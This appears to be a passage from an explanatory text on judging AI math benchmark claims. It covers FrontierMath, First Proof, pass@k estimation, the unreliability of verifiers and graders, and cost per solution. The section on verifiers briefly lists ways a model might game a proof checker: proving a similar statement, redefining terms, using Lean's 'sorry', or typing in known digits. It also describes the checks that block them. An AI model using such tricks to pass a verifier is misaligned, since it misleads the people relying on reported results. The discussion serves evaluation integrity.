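### Results that depend on one another

OpenAI's October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers relies on two other papers in the release, one on elliptic curves and one on modularity, a part of number theory. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both papers as unconfirmed.

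Suppose that each of the three papers has a 90% chance of containing no fatal error of its own, independently of the others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem needs all three papers to be right, so it has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% chance of holding. The chance of losing at least two of the three results is 19%, compared with about 3% if the papers did not depend on each other. Errors in a set of connected results therefore tend to remove several successes at once.

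Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after the release. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research at this level.

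The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722, if each repair concerned a different manuscript. They barely affect the solve rate, which would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2% even if the three withdrawals removed three of the 372 results. But people found these problems in four days, so 2.4% is a minimum for the error rate. More than half of the release had no complete Lean proof at that point, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

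Dependence on a shared result matters much less when that result has a formal proof. Lean has checked the model's theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and four other papers in the release cite that theorem. Any of the four could still contain a mistake, but it won't come from the theorem.

### What each kind of verifier can establish

The verifiers in current use differ in what they can establish and in what they leave for people to decide.

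| Verifier | Example | What acceptance establishes | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | FrontierMath Erdős | The formal statement is proved | Whether it is the intended statement, and whether the result is new |
| Bespoke program | FrontierMath: Open Problems | A proposed object or number passes a test | Whether passing the test amounts to a solution |
| Model grader | Aletheia's verifier | A model found no serious flaw | Almost everything |
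| Human referees | First Proof | Experts found at most minor flaws | Whether other experts would agree |

FrontierMath Erdős checks formal proofs with Comparator, a program that the organisation behind Lean maintains. Comparator keeps a trusted copy of the conjecture and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, using no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It also reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. A model therefore can't succeed by proving something similar, redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or using "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a claim without proof.

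People still have to check that the trusted copy matches what mathematicians meant. The statements of 50 of the 68 conjectures came from the Formal Conjectures library, and Bloom chose the best version where there were several. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation. For the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. The theorem on the Riemann zeta function takes only nine lines to state and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a reader who knows Lean can check it quickly, but a statement that needs many new definitions takes much longer.

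A bespoke check requires mathematicians to write a separate program for each problem, and the program may accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof. The benchmark HorizonMath accepts some formulas because their values match a reference number to high precision. Such matches can mislead, since even a number like e^(π√163), which differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, is not a whole number. HorizonMath's developers therefore recommend treating accepted formulas as conjectures until somebody proves them.

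The benchmark also uses a model to reject answers that get around the task, for example by typing in the known digits. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a more cautious rule for FrontierMath: Open Problems. When a program accepts a solution, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page, but adds the solution to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

Model graders are cheap enough to run on every answer, and Aletheia's grader ruled out 488 of 700, so the team didn't have to check those. But of the answers that it passed and people could grade, fewer than a third were technically correct. If a developer used a grader of this quality and reported 100 solved problems, about 32 of the answers would be technically correct and only six or seven would answer the intended question. Newer graders may well be better, but a solve rate that relies on one still deserves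 little weight unless it comes with the share of accepted answers that held up when people checked a sample.

Human referees can notice that a problem is trivial as stated, that a citation is missing or that an error is easy to repair, but they also disagree. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected to a step that Aletheia had justified only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". They could not settle the matter by discussion, and the team published a solution from another run instead. If the fifth mathematician had been the only referee, Aletheia's most interesting success would have counted as a failure.

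### Seven out of ten, by at least one system

The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, is the most complete test so far that relies on human referees. Its ten problems came from mathematicians' unpublished research. It tested four AI systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, and the other three came from academic groups, one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one at Princeton.

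The organisers received 39 of a possible 40 answers from four systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees graded them, with two or three referees for each answer. The process was anonymous in both directions, so the referees did not know which system had written an answer. They assessed novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. Howlett (2026) explains in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that an answer passed if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

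A combined total like this can be far higher than any single system's score. If four systems had each solved a different two of the ten problems, the total would have been eight, but each system's solve rate would have been 20%.

In this case one system came close to the total. Howlett reports that a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus solved six or seven problems, using ChatGPT as its base with the option to consult other companies' models. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The scores are ranges because some answers were borderline, and with ten problems each borderline grade changes the solve rate by ten percentage points.

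A mathematician who subscribed only to ChatGPT-5.5 Pro should therefore expect it to solve 40% to 50% of problems like these. Even the best system's score is uncertain because there were so few problems. If it solved six, a 95% confidence interval for its solve rate runs from about 26% to 88%. To reach the combined 70%, a user would have to run all four systems and then work out which answers were right. The organisers needed thirty referees to do that checking.

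### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmarks whose problems have known answers seem to avoid these difficulties, since a program can compare each answer with a stored one. The original FrontierMath, for example, has hundreds of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote for it. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns its answer. The model gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

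On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50.

If the stored answer is wrong, the program marks a correct answer as a failure. Suppose 20% of the stored answers on a test are wrong and a model can solve 60% of the problems, whether or not the stored answer is right. Unless the model makes the same mistakes as the answer key, its score will be 0.8 × 60% = 48%. A perfect model would score 80%, and people might conclude that the last fifth of the test was too hard for AI. The errors also reduce differences between models, so true solve rates of 60% and 50% would appear as 48% and 40%.

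Errors can also raise a score. A model may make the same common mistake as the answer key, or a flaw in the question may make the stored answer easy to guess. The 42% counts errors of every kind, and correcting a question may not change its answer, so the figure doesn't estimate how far the old FrontierMath scores were off.

Removing problems also changes the denominator. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, and the seven that Epoch AI removed were all among its failures, its score would rise from 40% to 47% even if none of its other grades changed. Scores from before and after June 2026 are therefore comparable only if somebody regrades the old answers with the new key, and a FrontierMath score should always come with the benchmark version.

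## Allowing for repeated attempts

Two developers can run the same model on the same problems with the same verifier and report very different solve rates if one tries each problem once and the other tries each a hundred times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. A hundred attempts will all fail only 0.6% of the time, so a developer who makes that many will almost certainly have a solution to announce. A customer who pays for one attempt will get no solution 95% of the time.

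If a model solves a problem with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts don't influence each other, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over the attempted set gives pass@k, and setting k to 1 gives pass@1. In practice, p varies from problem to problem, and nobody knows its exact value for any of them.

### From k answers to one score

After k attempts a developer has k answers and needs a rule for turning them into a score. These are the usual ones:

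| Score | Rule | What a user needs to get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Grade a single answer | Nothing extra |
| Majority vote | Submit the most common answer | Short answers that can match exactly |
| Best of k, chosen by a model | Submit the answer a model ranks highest | A model that ranks answers well |
| pass@k | Count the problem as solved if any answer is right | A verifier that recognises a right answer |

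Pass@k is the highest solve rate that any method of choosing among k answers can reach, because no method can choose a correct answer when all k are wrong. Without a verifier, a user can get the pass@1 rate, sometimes the majority-vote rate, and whatever rate the model's own ranking of its answers achieves, but not pass@k.

Allowing repeated attempts can raise a solve rate substantially. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 small programming tasks. It solved 37.7% with one answer per task. With 100 answers per task, at least one passed the hidden tests on 77.5% of the tasks. When the team instead picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. About five sixths of the gain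 from the extra attempts therefore depended on using the tests to select an answer.

When the answer is a formal proof, checking it with Lean is as good as running those tests. Anyone can run Lean, so a user who pays for k attempts can obtain the pass@k of a system that writes Lean proofs. If the proofs are in ordinary prose, somebody has to read up to k of them to find a correct one.

Majority voting needs no verifier, but it works only if answers can be compared exactly. OpenAI used it in September 2024 to test its o1 model on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, on which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives three scores for the same model on the 2024 exams: 74% with one answer per question, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 answers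 and OpenAI graded the top one. A user who asked each question once would have scored 74%, and one who asked 64 times and took the most common answer could have scored 83%, but the 93% required OpenAI's scoring function.

OpenAI released only an earlier version, o1-preview, that day, so nobody outside the company could have obtained any of these scores. o1-preview scored 44.6% with one answer and 56.7% with a vote.

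Voting favours the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers. If the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 65 attempts will be right about 95% of the time, but this falls to about 5% if the model gives the right one 40% of the time. When the wrong answers are scattered over many values, a right answer can win with a much smaller share. Voting can therefore lower a score. OpenAI reported that o1's score on a set of biology questions fell slightly, from 69.2% with one answer to 68.4% with a vote among 64. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), a benchmark of altered competition problems, plots majority vote and pass@k for the same models, so a reader can see how much of the gain from repeated attempts is available without a verifier.

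Two correct proofs rarely match word for word, so voting is little use for choosing between them, and developers have a model choose instead. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had six models write proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each answer that went to the human judges, the model wrote 32 proofs and judged them itself, two at a time, in a knockout tournament. GPT-5 came first with 38% of the points. One of the judges looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that the models would probably have scored below 10% without this selection. That is one person's impression of a subset, but if it is roughly right, most of the 38% came from generating and choosing among many proofs, and a user who asked GPT-5 for a single proof would have got a much weaker result.

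A fallible verifier causes more trouble as the number of attempts rises. Suppose a model's attempts at some hard class of problem are right 1% of the time, and a verifier passes every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If the developer allows up to 100 attempts per problem and stops at the first answer the verifier accepts, about 95% of the problems will have an accepted answer. Only about a third of those answers will be right, so the true solve rate is 32%. More attempts would push the share of problems with an accepted answer towards 100%, but two thirds of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

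More attempts also make lucky guesses more likely. Someone who knows no mathematics and guesses a random number from 0 to 999 has a 0.1% chance of getting an AIME question right. With 1,000 random guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 63%, so the guesser's expected pass@1000 score would be about 9.5 out of 15. High values of k make sense only for formal proofs or for questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess, such as the large integers and complicated expressions in FrontierMath.

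Readers also have to check what the developer counts as one attempt. In Balunovic and colleagues' tests on contests with numerical answers, an attempt is one answer, which the model can't take back. On FrontierMath Erdős, an attempt is up to 72 hours of work by an agent that can test its Lean code, discard it, start again and hand parts of the job to subagents. One attempt may contain many failed drafts, so pass@1 on this benchmark already includes a good deal of retrying with a verifier. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the pass@1 of a plain model that gives a single answer.

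### Estimating pass@k

Making k attempts at each problem and counting the problems solved at least once measures pass@k but wastes information, because a problem solved once in ten attempts counts the same as one solved ten times. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating p from the attempts and putting it into the formula above gives a biased result, meaning that the error does not average out over many repetitions.

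For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, so its true pass@2 is 75%. A tester makes two attempts and uses the share that succeed to estimate pass@2. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and the estimate is 0%. One succeeds half the time, and the estimate is 75%. Both succeed the remaining quarter of the time, and the estimate is 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%, well below the true 75%.

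Chen and colleagues' estimator, now the standard one, avoids the bias. For a problem with n attempts, of which c succeeded,

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula estimates how often k attempts, picked at random from the n made, would include at least one success. A pick contains no success only if all k attempts come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. Dividing that by C(n, k) gives the share of picks with no success, and subtracting this share from 1 gives the share with at least one. Averaging these estimates over all the problems gives the pass@k for the whole set. In the two-attempt case above, the estimates become 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%, as they should.

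The method needs at least k attempts at each problem, and it works better with more. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. They also found that the best level of randomness in the output depends on k. For one of their models, a low level was best for pass@1 and a much higher one for pass@100, because varied answers are more likely to include a right one. A developer's pass@1 and pass@100 figures may therefore come from the same model run at different settings.

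### GPT-6 Astra's extra attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom report both official and extra attempts on FrontierMath Erdős. In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI also tried most of the conjectures again with the same pre-release model, usually more than once. Over all attempts, including the official ones, the model solved five conjectures at least once.

Problem 1, the conjecture from 1931, was solved in two of four attempts. Four attempts form six possible pairs, and only one pair consists of the two failures, so the estimated pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 = 83%. For a problem solved in one of three attempts, one of the three possible pairs consists of two failures, so the estimate is 67%.

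| Problem | Solved in | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| The other 63 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected number solved | | 3.17 | 4.17 | 5 |
| Share of the 68 | | 4.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |

These estimates are higher than the official score of 2.9%, even for a single attempt, and it would be a mistake to quote any of them as the model's score. The estimator assumes n attempts under the same conditions, with n fixed in advance. But Epoch AI stresses that the extra attempts had larger budgets and varying agent setups, and that some conjectures got more attempts than others.

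The budgets seem to matter more than the retries. All ten solutions of problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, the official limit, while all four solutions of the other three problems cost more. Counting only solutions within the limit would therefore give 2 of 68 for one, two or three attempts, with no rise to 7.4%. This isn't quite a fair test either, since an agent with a $300 limit may pace its work differently. Still, the table is poor evidence that simply repeating the official run would find more proofs.

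With three attempts at a problem, the pass@3 estimate can only be 0% or 100%, so the 100% for problems 548 and 571 in the last column does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is sure to solve them in three attempts. If its true chance on each attempt is one in three, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. The estimator is right on average over many problems and repetitions.

Seven of the 63 unsolved conjectures do not appear among those that Epoch AI tried at least twice, and some of the rest had only two attempts. Strictly, pass@3 cannot be estimated from so few attempts. Counting these conjectures as 0% makes the 7.4% the share of conjectures solved at least once, and further attempts could only raise it.

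### Working back from pass@k to pass@1

Often a developer reports pass@k, or something like it, when the reader wants to know pass@1. Pass@1 can't be calculated exactly from pass@k, but it lies between pass@k divided by k and pass@k itself, because k attempts can multiply the chance of success by at most k.

OpenAI reported a solve rate of 9.3% in its October 2026 release. A single prompt reportedly produced almost every result, but OpenAI could have run it more than once per problem. If it made one attempt at each problem, the 9.3% is a pass@1. If it made four and kept the best, the pass@1 is between 2.3% and 9.3%. The low end applies if only one of the four attempts succeeded on each solved problem, and the high end if all four did.

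### Why an average cannot be extrapolated

Readers cannot work out from pass@1 alone how many problems a model would solve with more attempts. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of about 3% on a list of 68 problems. If it has the same 3% chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each would solve about 95% of them. If it is certain to solve two of the problems and has no chance on the other 66, 100 attempts at each would still solve only 3%.

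A larger experiment shows which of the two is closer to the truth on at least one benchmark. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 problems from the three easier tiers of FrontierMath and reported the results in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). The last column of the table below gives the solve rates that would follow if every problem had the same chance of being solved.

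| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99.9% |

Extrapolating from the first row would have predicted more solved problems from two attempts than GPT-5 achieved in 32. The model mostly solved the same problems each time. It solved 85 in an average run and 101 in an average pair of runs, so it must have solved an average of 85 + 85 − 101 = 69 in both. If GPT-5 solved a problem in one run, it therefore had about an 81% chance of solving it again in the next.

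Some earlier studies had found that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k, which would mean that every doubling of attempts adds the same gain. On FrontierMath, the gain shrank from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the fifth. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, though it could not rule out very slow growth without a limit. As a check, it made 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and all 1,000 failed.

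That result is less conclusive than it sounds. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, the model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving it on any one attempt and would need about 700 attempts to have an even chance. Epoch AI would count such a problem as within reach. Yet if all ten problems had been of this kind, there would have been a 38% chance that 1,000 attempts would all fail.

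Part of the ceiling may also come from wrong stored answers, which retries cannot fix. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems but later found errors of some kind in 42%.

The study also found that which of two models ranks higher can depend on the number of attempts. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 27% of the problems in one run, slightly fewer than GPT-5. After 16 runs, it had solved 49% and GPT-5 had solved 45%. A developer could therefore present either model as the better one, using accurate figures, by choosing how many runs to report.

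Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what determines the shape of such a curve. They used many repeated attempts at 128 competition problems by Pythia, a family of small language models. On each individual problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k requires. But the average over all the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, in which each doubling of k reduces the remaining failures by a constant factor.

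The two findings are compatible because the easy problems are solved early, leaving mostly the hardest ones. Suppose the single-attempt chances on a long list of problems are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average chance is 50%, and the average failure rate after k attempts is 1 ÷ (k + 1). Nine attempts are enough to solve 90% of the problems, but reaching 99% takes 99 attempts. If every problem had a 50% chance instead, seven attempts would be enough for 99%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the number of very hard problems also follows a power law as their single-attempt chances approach zero. Gains from further attempts therefore depend almost entirely on problems the model practically never solves in one attempt, and pass@1 provides hardly any information about those.

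More attempts at each problem make lower success rates detectable, but *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that a rate below 1/n will probably look like zero after n attempts. That project aimed for 16,384 attempts per problem to study pass@k for k up to 10,000, which was feasible because the problems were easy enough and the models small enough. When fewer attempts are possible, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution of single-attempt success rates, treating apparent zeros as "somewhere below 1/n", and calculate pass@k from the curve. In tests on artificial data with known answers, this cut the error in the estimated rate of improvement to about a tenth of the usual method's. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the standard ways of fitting these curves have statistical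 flaws, which do the most damage when there are few attempts.

On FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra never solved, or only about three each. 172 straight failures would be nearly impossible if the model had a 5% chance on each attempt, but they would happen 18% of the time if it had a 1% chance. Suppose it made 100 attempts at each of the 68 conjectures with the larger budgets. If it has no chance on the 63 unsolved ones, it would finish with 5 solutions, or 7%. If it has a 1% chance on each attempt at them, it would finish with about 45, or 66%. The existing attempts don't rule out either result.

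### How far chance can move a score

The size of the test also adds uncertainty to a solve rate, which checking the answers more carefully can't remove. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's official score is 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true solve rate of 10% would solve two or fewer problems only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.4% would solve two or more only 2.5% of the time. Rates between these are reasonably compatible with the result.

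Published error bars are often narrower than this. The website for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark uses bars of one standard error on each side, which for 2 of 68 means roughly 1% to 5%. These bars are meant to cover the true rate about two times in three, rather than 19 times in 20. For a model that solves none of the 68, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the bar disappears, although the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

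An interval can also show either how much the score would vary if the same model tried the same problems again, or how much it would vary on other problems of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so another official run would probably give about the same score. Even with the larger budgets, the score would typically vary by about 1.2 percentage points between runs, assuming the success rates in the table above are accurate. The interval of 0.4% to 10% is much wider because it allows for a different choice of 68 conjectures, of which the model might have solved none, or six.

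Making more runs reduces only the variation between runs. Balunovic and colleagues ask each model every question four times and average the results, which gives a more stable pass@1. To check this, they collected 100 answers per question from each of four models and divided them into 25 sets of four. Each model's 25 scores were close together. But their confidence intervals treat all the answers as independent. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests with 130 questions in total, and the reported margin of 2.4 points is the margin for 520 separate questions. If GPT-5 got each question either right all four times or wrong all four times, the four runs would contain no more information than one, and the margin would be 4.9 points. For predicting the model's score on next year's contests, the right margin is somewhere between the two.

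According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in the old version of the benchmark when a person typed them into the ChatGPT website, and six again when Epoch AI ran the model through its own software. It solved only four problems both times, so its pass@2, which counts problems solved in at least one of the two runs, was eight, or 17%. The post describes the 13% as a record, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but adds that the lead was not statistically significant. Two of the six solved problems changed from one run to the next, so a lead of one problem could easily have been reversed.

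These scores are now only of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model on the corrected version of Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro would probably not have reached that score with any number of retries. The improvement came from newer models and a corrected answer key.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

When two models try the same list of problems, only those that one solves and the other fails are evidence about which model is better. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 rests on two such problems. Even if all of them favored the same model, it would take at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

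The same caution applies to First Proof (2026), which released results for its third batch of ten research problems in October. GPT-6 Astra, asked directly, solved seven. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs GPT-6 Astra with much more computation, solved nine. On ten problems, a difference of two is weak evidence that the harness helps. The evidence is stronger because ProofCouncil also solved two more problems in the previous batch, which had different problems, than the OpenAI model it was using then.

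Repeated attempts can strengthen a comparison in the same way. On problem 74, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all six attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 failed its only attempt. If the models had the same chance of solving this problem, the one failure was equally likely to be any of the seven attempts, so it would be Claude Fable 5.1's one time in seven. On problem 126, with four successes and one failure, the chance is one in five. Both results together would happen one time in 35, which is much stronger evidence than the official scores alone.

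The one-in-35 figure is somewhat too favourable to GPT-6 Astra, because these two problems attracted attention only after it had solved them, and because some of its attempts used other settings. To settle the comparison with the rival models, Epoch AI would have to give them several more attempts at both problems under the same conditions. The repeated successes do rule out the possibility that GPT-6 Astra's two official successes were flukes. If its true chance on problem 74 were only 50%, it would have solved it six times in a row less than 2% of the time. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the solutions also vary, with three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

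## Working out the compute spent per solution

More attempts, longer attempts and larger teams of agents can all raise a solve rate, and all of them use more inference compute. A reader who wants to know what a system can do for a given amount of money therefore needs the cost per solution:

cost per solution = spending on all attempts, failures included ÷ problems solved

Developers usually quote only the cost of the attempts that succeeded, which is less than the full cost per solution. Suppose a system makes three attempts at each of ten problems, every attempt costs $100, and only one of the 30 attempts succeeds. The successful attempt cost $100, and the three attempts at that problem cost $300. But the full cost per solution is $3,000, because nobody knew beforehand which problem the system would solve, so the developer had to pay for all 30 attempts.

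If each problem gets one attempt, the cost per solution is the average cost of an attempt divided by the solve rate. At $300 per attempt, a solve rate of 30% means $1,000 per solution, and a solve rate of 3% means $10,000. The cost of a successful attempt is a good estimate of the cost per solution only when nearly every attempt succeeds.

### What the FrontierMath Erdős solutions cost

In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra spent $218 on its disproof of problem 74 and $247 on its proof of problem 126. A press release could truthfully have described these as two important open problems solved for less than $250 each. But the model also failed on 66 other conjectures, with a limit of $300 on each:

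(66 × $300 + $218 + $247) ÷ 2 = $10,133

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000, which they think may be modest for an important open problem. That is more than 40 times the average cost of the successful attempts.

The $10,000 is an average over the whole list, not the cost of proving a particular conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried them and never solved most of the others, so 33 attempts at one of the unsolved problems could easily use up $10,000 without producing a proof. The average is also uncertain because it rests on only two solutions. The confidence interval for the solve rate, 0.4% to 10%, corresponds to a cost per solution of roughly $3,000 to $75,000.

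The other four models used up the budget on every conjecture, spending about $20,400 each. Because they solved none, only a rough minimum can be estimated for their cost per solution. Their true solve rates could be as high as about 5%, so a solution from any of them would probably cost at least $6,000 on average.

### A budget metered at another model's prices

These costs include a correction that Adamczewski and Bloom made after the run. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the harness metered its spending at the per-token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped when the meter reached $300 had cost between $545 and $572.

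Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and accepted only solutions that had cost at most $300 at the actual prices. The solutions to problems 74 and 126 met this limit. They excluded the disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405, although the meter would have shown a little over $200. The failures needed no correction, since an attempt that fails with $550 would presumably also have failed with $300.

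The correction can't fully reproduce a run with the intended limit. When the model had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left, and the model planned its work around those figures. If the tool had shown that the money was almost gone, the model might have hurried to finish a proof or given up on an ambitious approach earlier. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted this flaw because the alternative was to discard the run.

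The correction also affects the $10,000 figure, which assumes $300 for each failure and so estimates what a user who enforced the limit would pay. At the actual prices, the 65 attempts that found nothing and the three that found a proof cost between $36,000 and $38,000 in total. That is about $18,000 to $19,000 for each of the two solutions that counted, or a little over $12,000 each if problem 1 is included.

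### How the budget changes the score

Every unsuccessful attempt in the official run used at least $545, so it is possible to work out roughly what the score would have been with lower limits:

| Limit per attempt | Solved, out of 68 | Solve rate | Total spending | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | 0% | $13,600 | – |
| $250 | 2 | 2.9% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| $300 | 2 | 2.9% | $20,300 | $10,100 |
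| $400 | 2 | 2.9% | $26,900 | $13,400 |
| $450 | 3 | 4.4% | $30,100 | $10,000 |
| $545 | 3 | 4.4% | $36,300 | $12,100 |

A tester who picked the spending limit after seeing the results could choose $250 to make the model look cheap, or $450 to raise its solve rate by half with almost no change in the cost per solution. With a limit of $200, GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero, like its rivals. Epoch AI therefore describes the 3% as the result "in this scaffold, at this budget" ("scaffold" is another word for harness).

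The pattern in the table is partly due to luck. In Epoch AI's repeated attempts, the six disproofs of problem 74 cost from $47 to $271, and the four proofs of problem 126 cost from $154 to $249. Four of the disproofs and two of the proofs cost less than $200. A repeat of the official run with a $200 limit would therefore probably solve at least one of the two problems, although some of the repeated attempts used different settings. The table also rests on the assumption that the agent would have worked the same way under any limit.

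The extra attempts, many with larger budgets, show how quickly the cost of further solutions can rise. Over all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures, and Adamczewski and Bloom put the total at over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per conjecture solved. Someone who wanted to impress could add up only the cheapest success on each of the five:

$405 + $47 + $154 + $363 + $617 = $1,586

All 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total spending. Five of them solved open Erdős problems for under $1,600 combined, but reporting only that figure would understate the total by a factor of about 140.

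Compared with the official run, the extra attempts cost about $200,000 more and added three solutions that the official score doesn't include, or about $67,000 each. This figure understates the cost per new solution, because the official run had already found one of the three, the disproof of problem 1. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions. Their results support this, but each additional solution cost several times as much as each of the first two. They call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

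### The same model on easier problems

The cost per solution depends on the problems at least as much as on the model. In the October 2026 batch of First Proof, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems for a total of $36. That works out to about $5 per solution, or about 1/2,000 of the cost per solution on FrontierMath Erdős. Each First Proof problem was known to have a solution of at most 12 pages, and the model could write its answers in ordinary prose.

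First Proof publishes the total for each system, with the failures included, so the cost per solution takes one division:

| System and batch | Solved, out of 10 | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone, June | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| OpenAI model alone, October | 7 | $36 | $5 |
| ProofCouncil, June | 7 | $3,200 | $457 |
| ProofCouncil, October | 9 | $1,888 | $210 |
| System built on Kimi K3, October | 0 | about $2,000 | – |

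In October, the ProofCouncil harness solved two more problems than the model alone. Those two cost an extra $1,852, or $926 each, which can't be seen from the average of $210. High spending alone is not evidence of success. The system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every answer it submitted had major errors.

The $36 doesn't include the cost of checking the answers. Thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the answers from all five systems, and their time was surely worth far more than $36. On FrontierMath Erdős, the checking is automatic, but the model has to spend part of its budget writing the proof in Lean. A fair comparison of two costs has to establish which of them includes checking the proof.

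### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 OpenAI spent far more compute on a single problem than anyone reported in the cases above. According to OpenAI, the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT‑6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens (those a model generates rather than reads), out of about 300 billion for all the problems in the effort.

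Simon Willison worked out that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra. That is $50 per million tokens, so the two totals are:

Navier–Stokes: 130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million
All problems: 300,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $15 million

The first figure is the cost of all the work on the problem that OpenAI solved. The second also includes work on the other Millennium problems, which the agents did not solve, so it is the right figure for calculating the cost per solution. If only a solved Millennium problem counts as a solution, the effort cost $15 million per solution at these prices.

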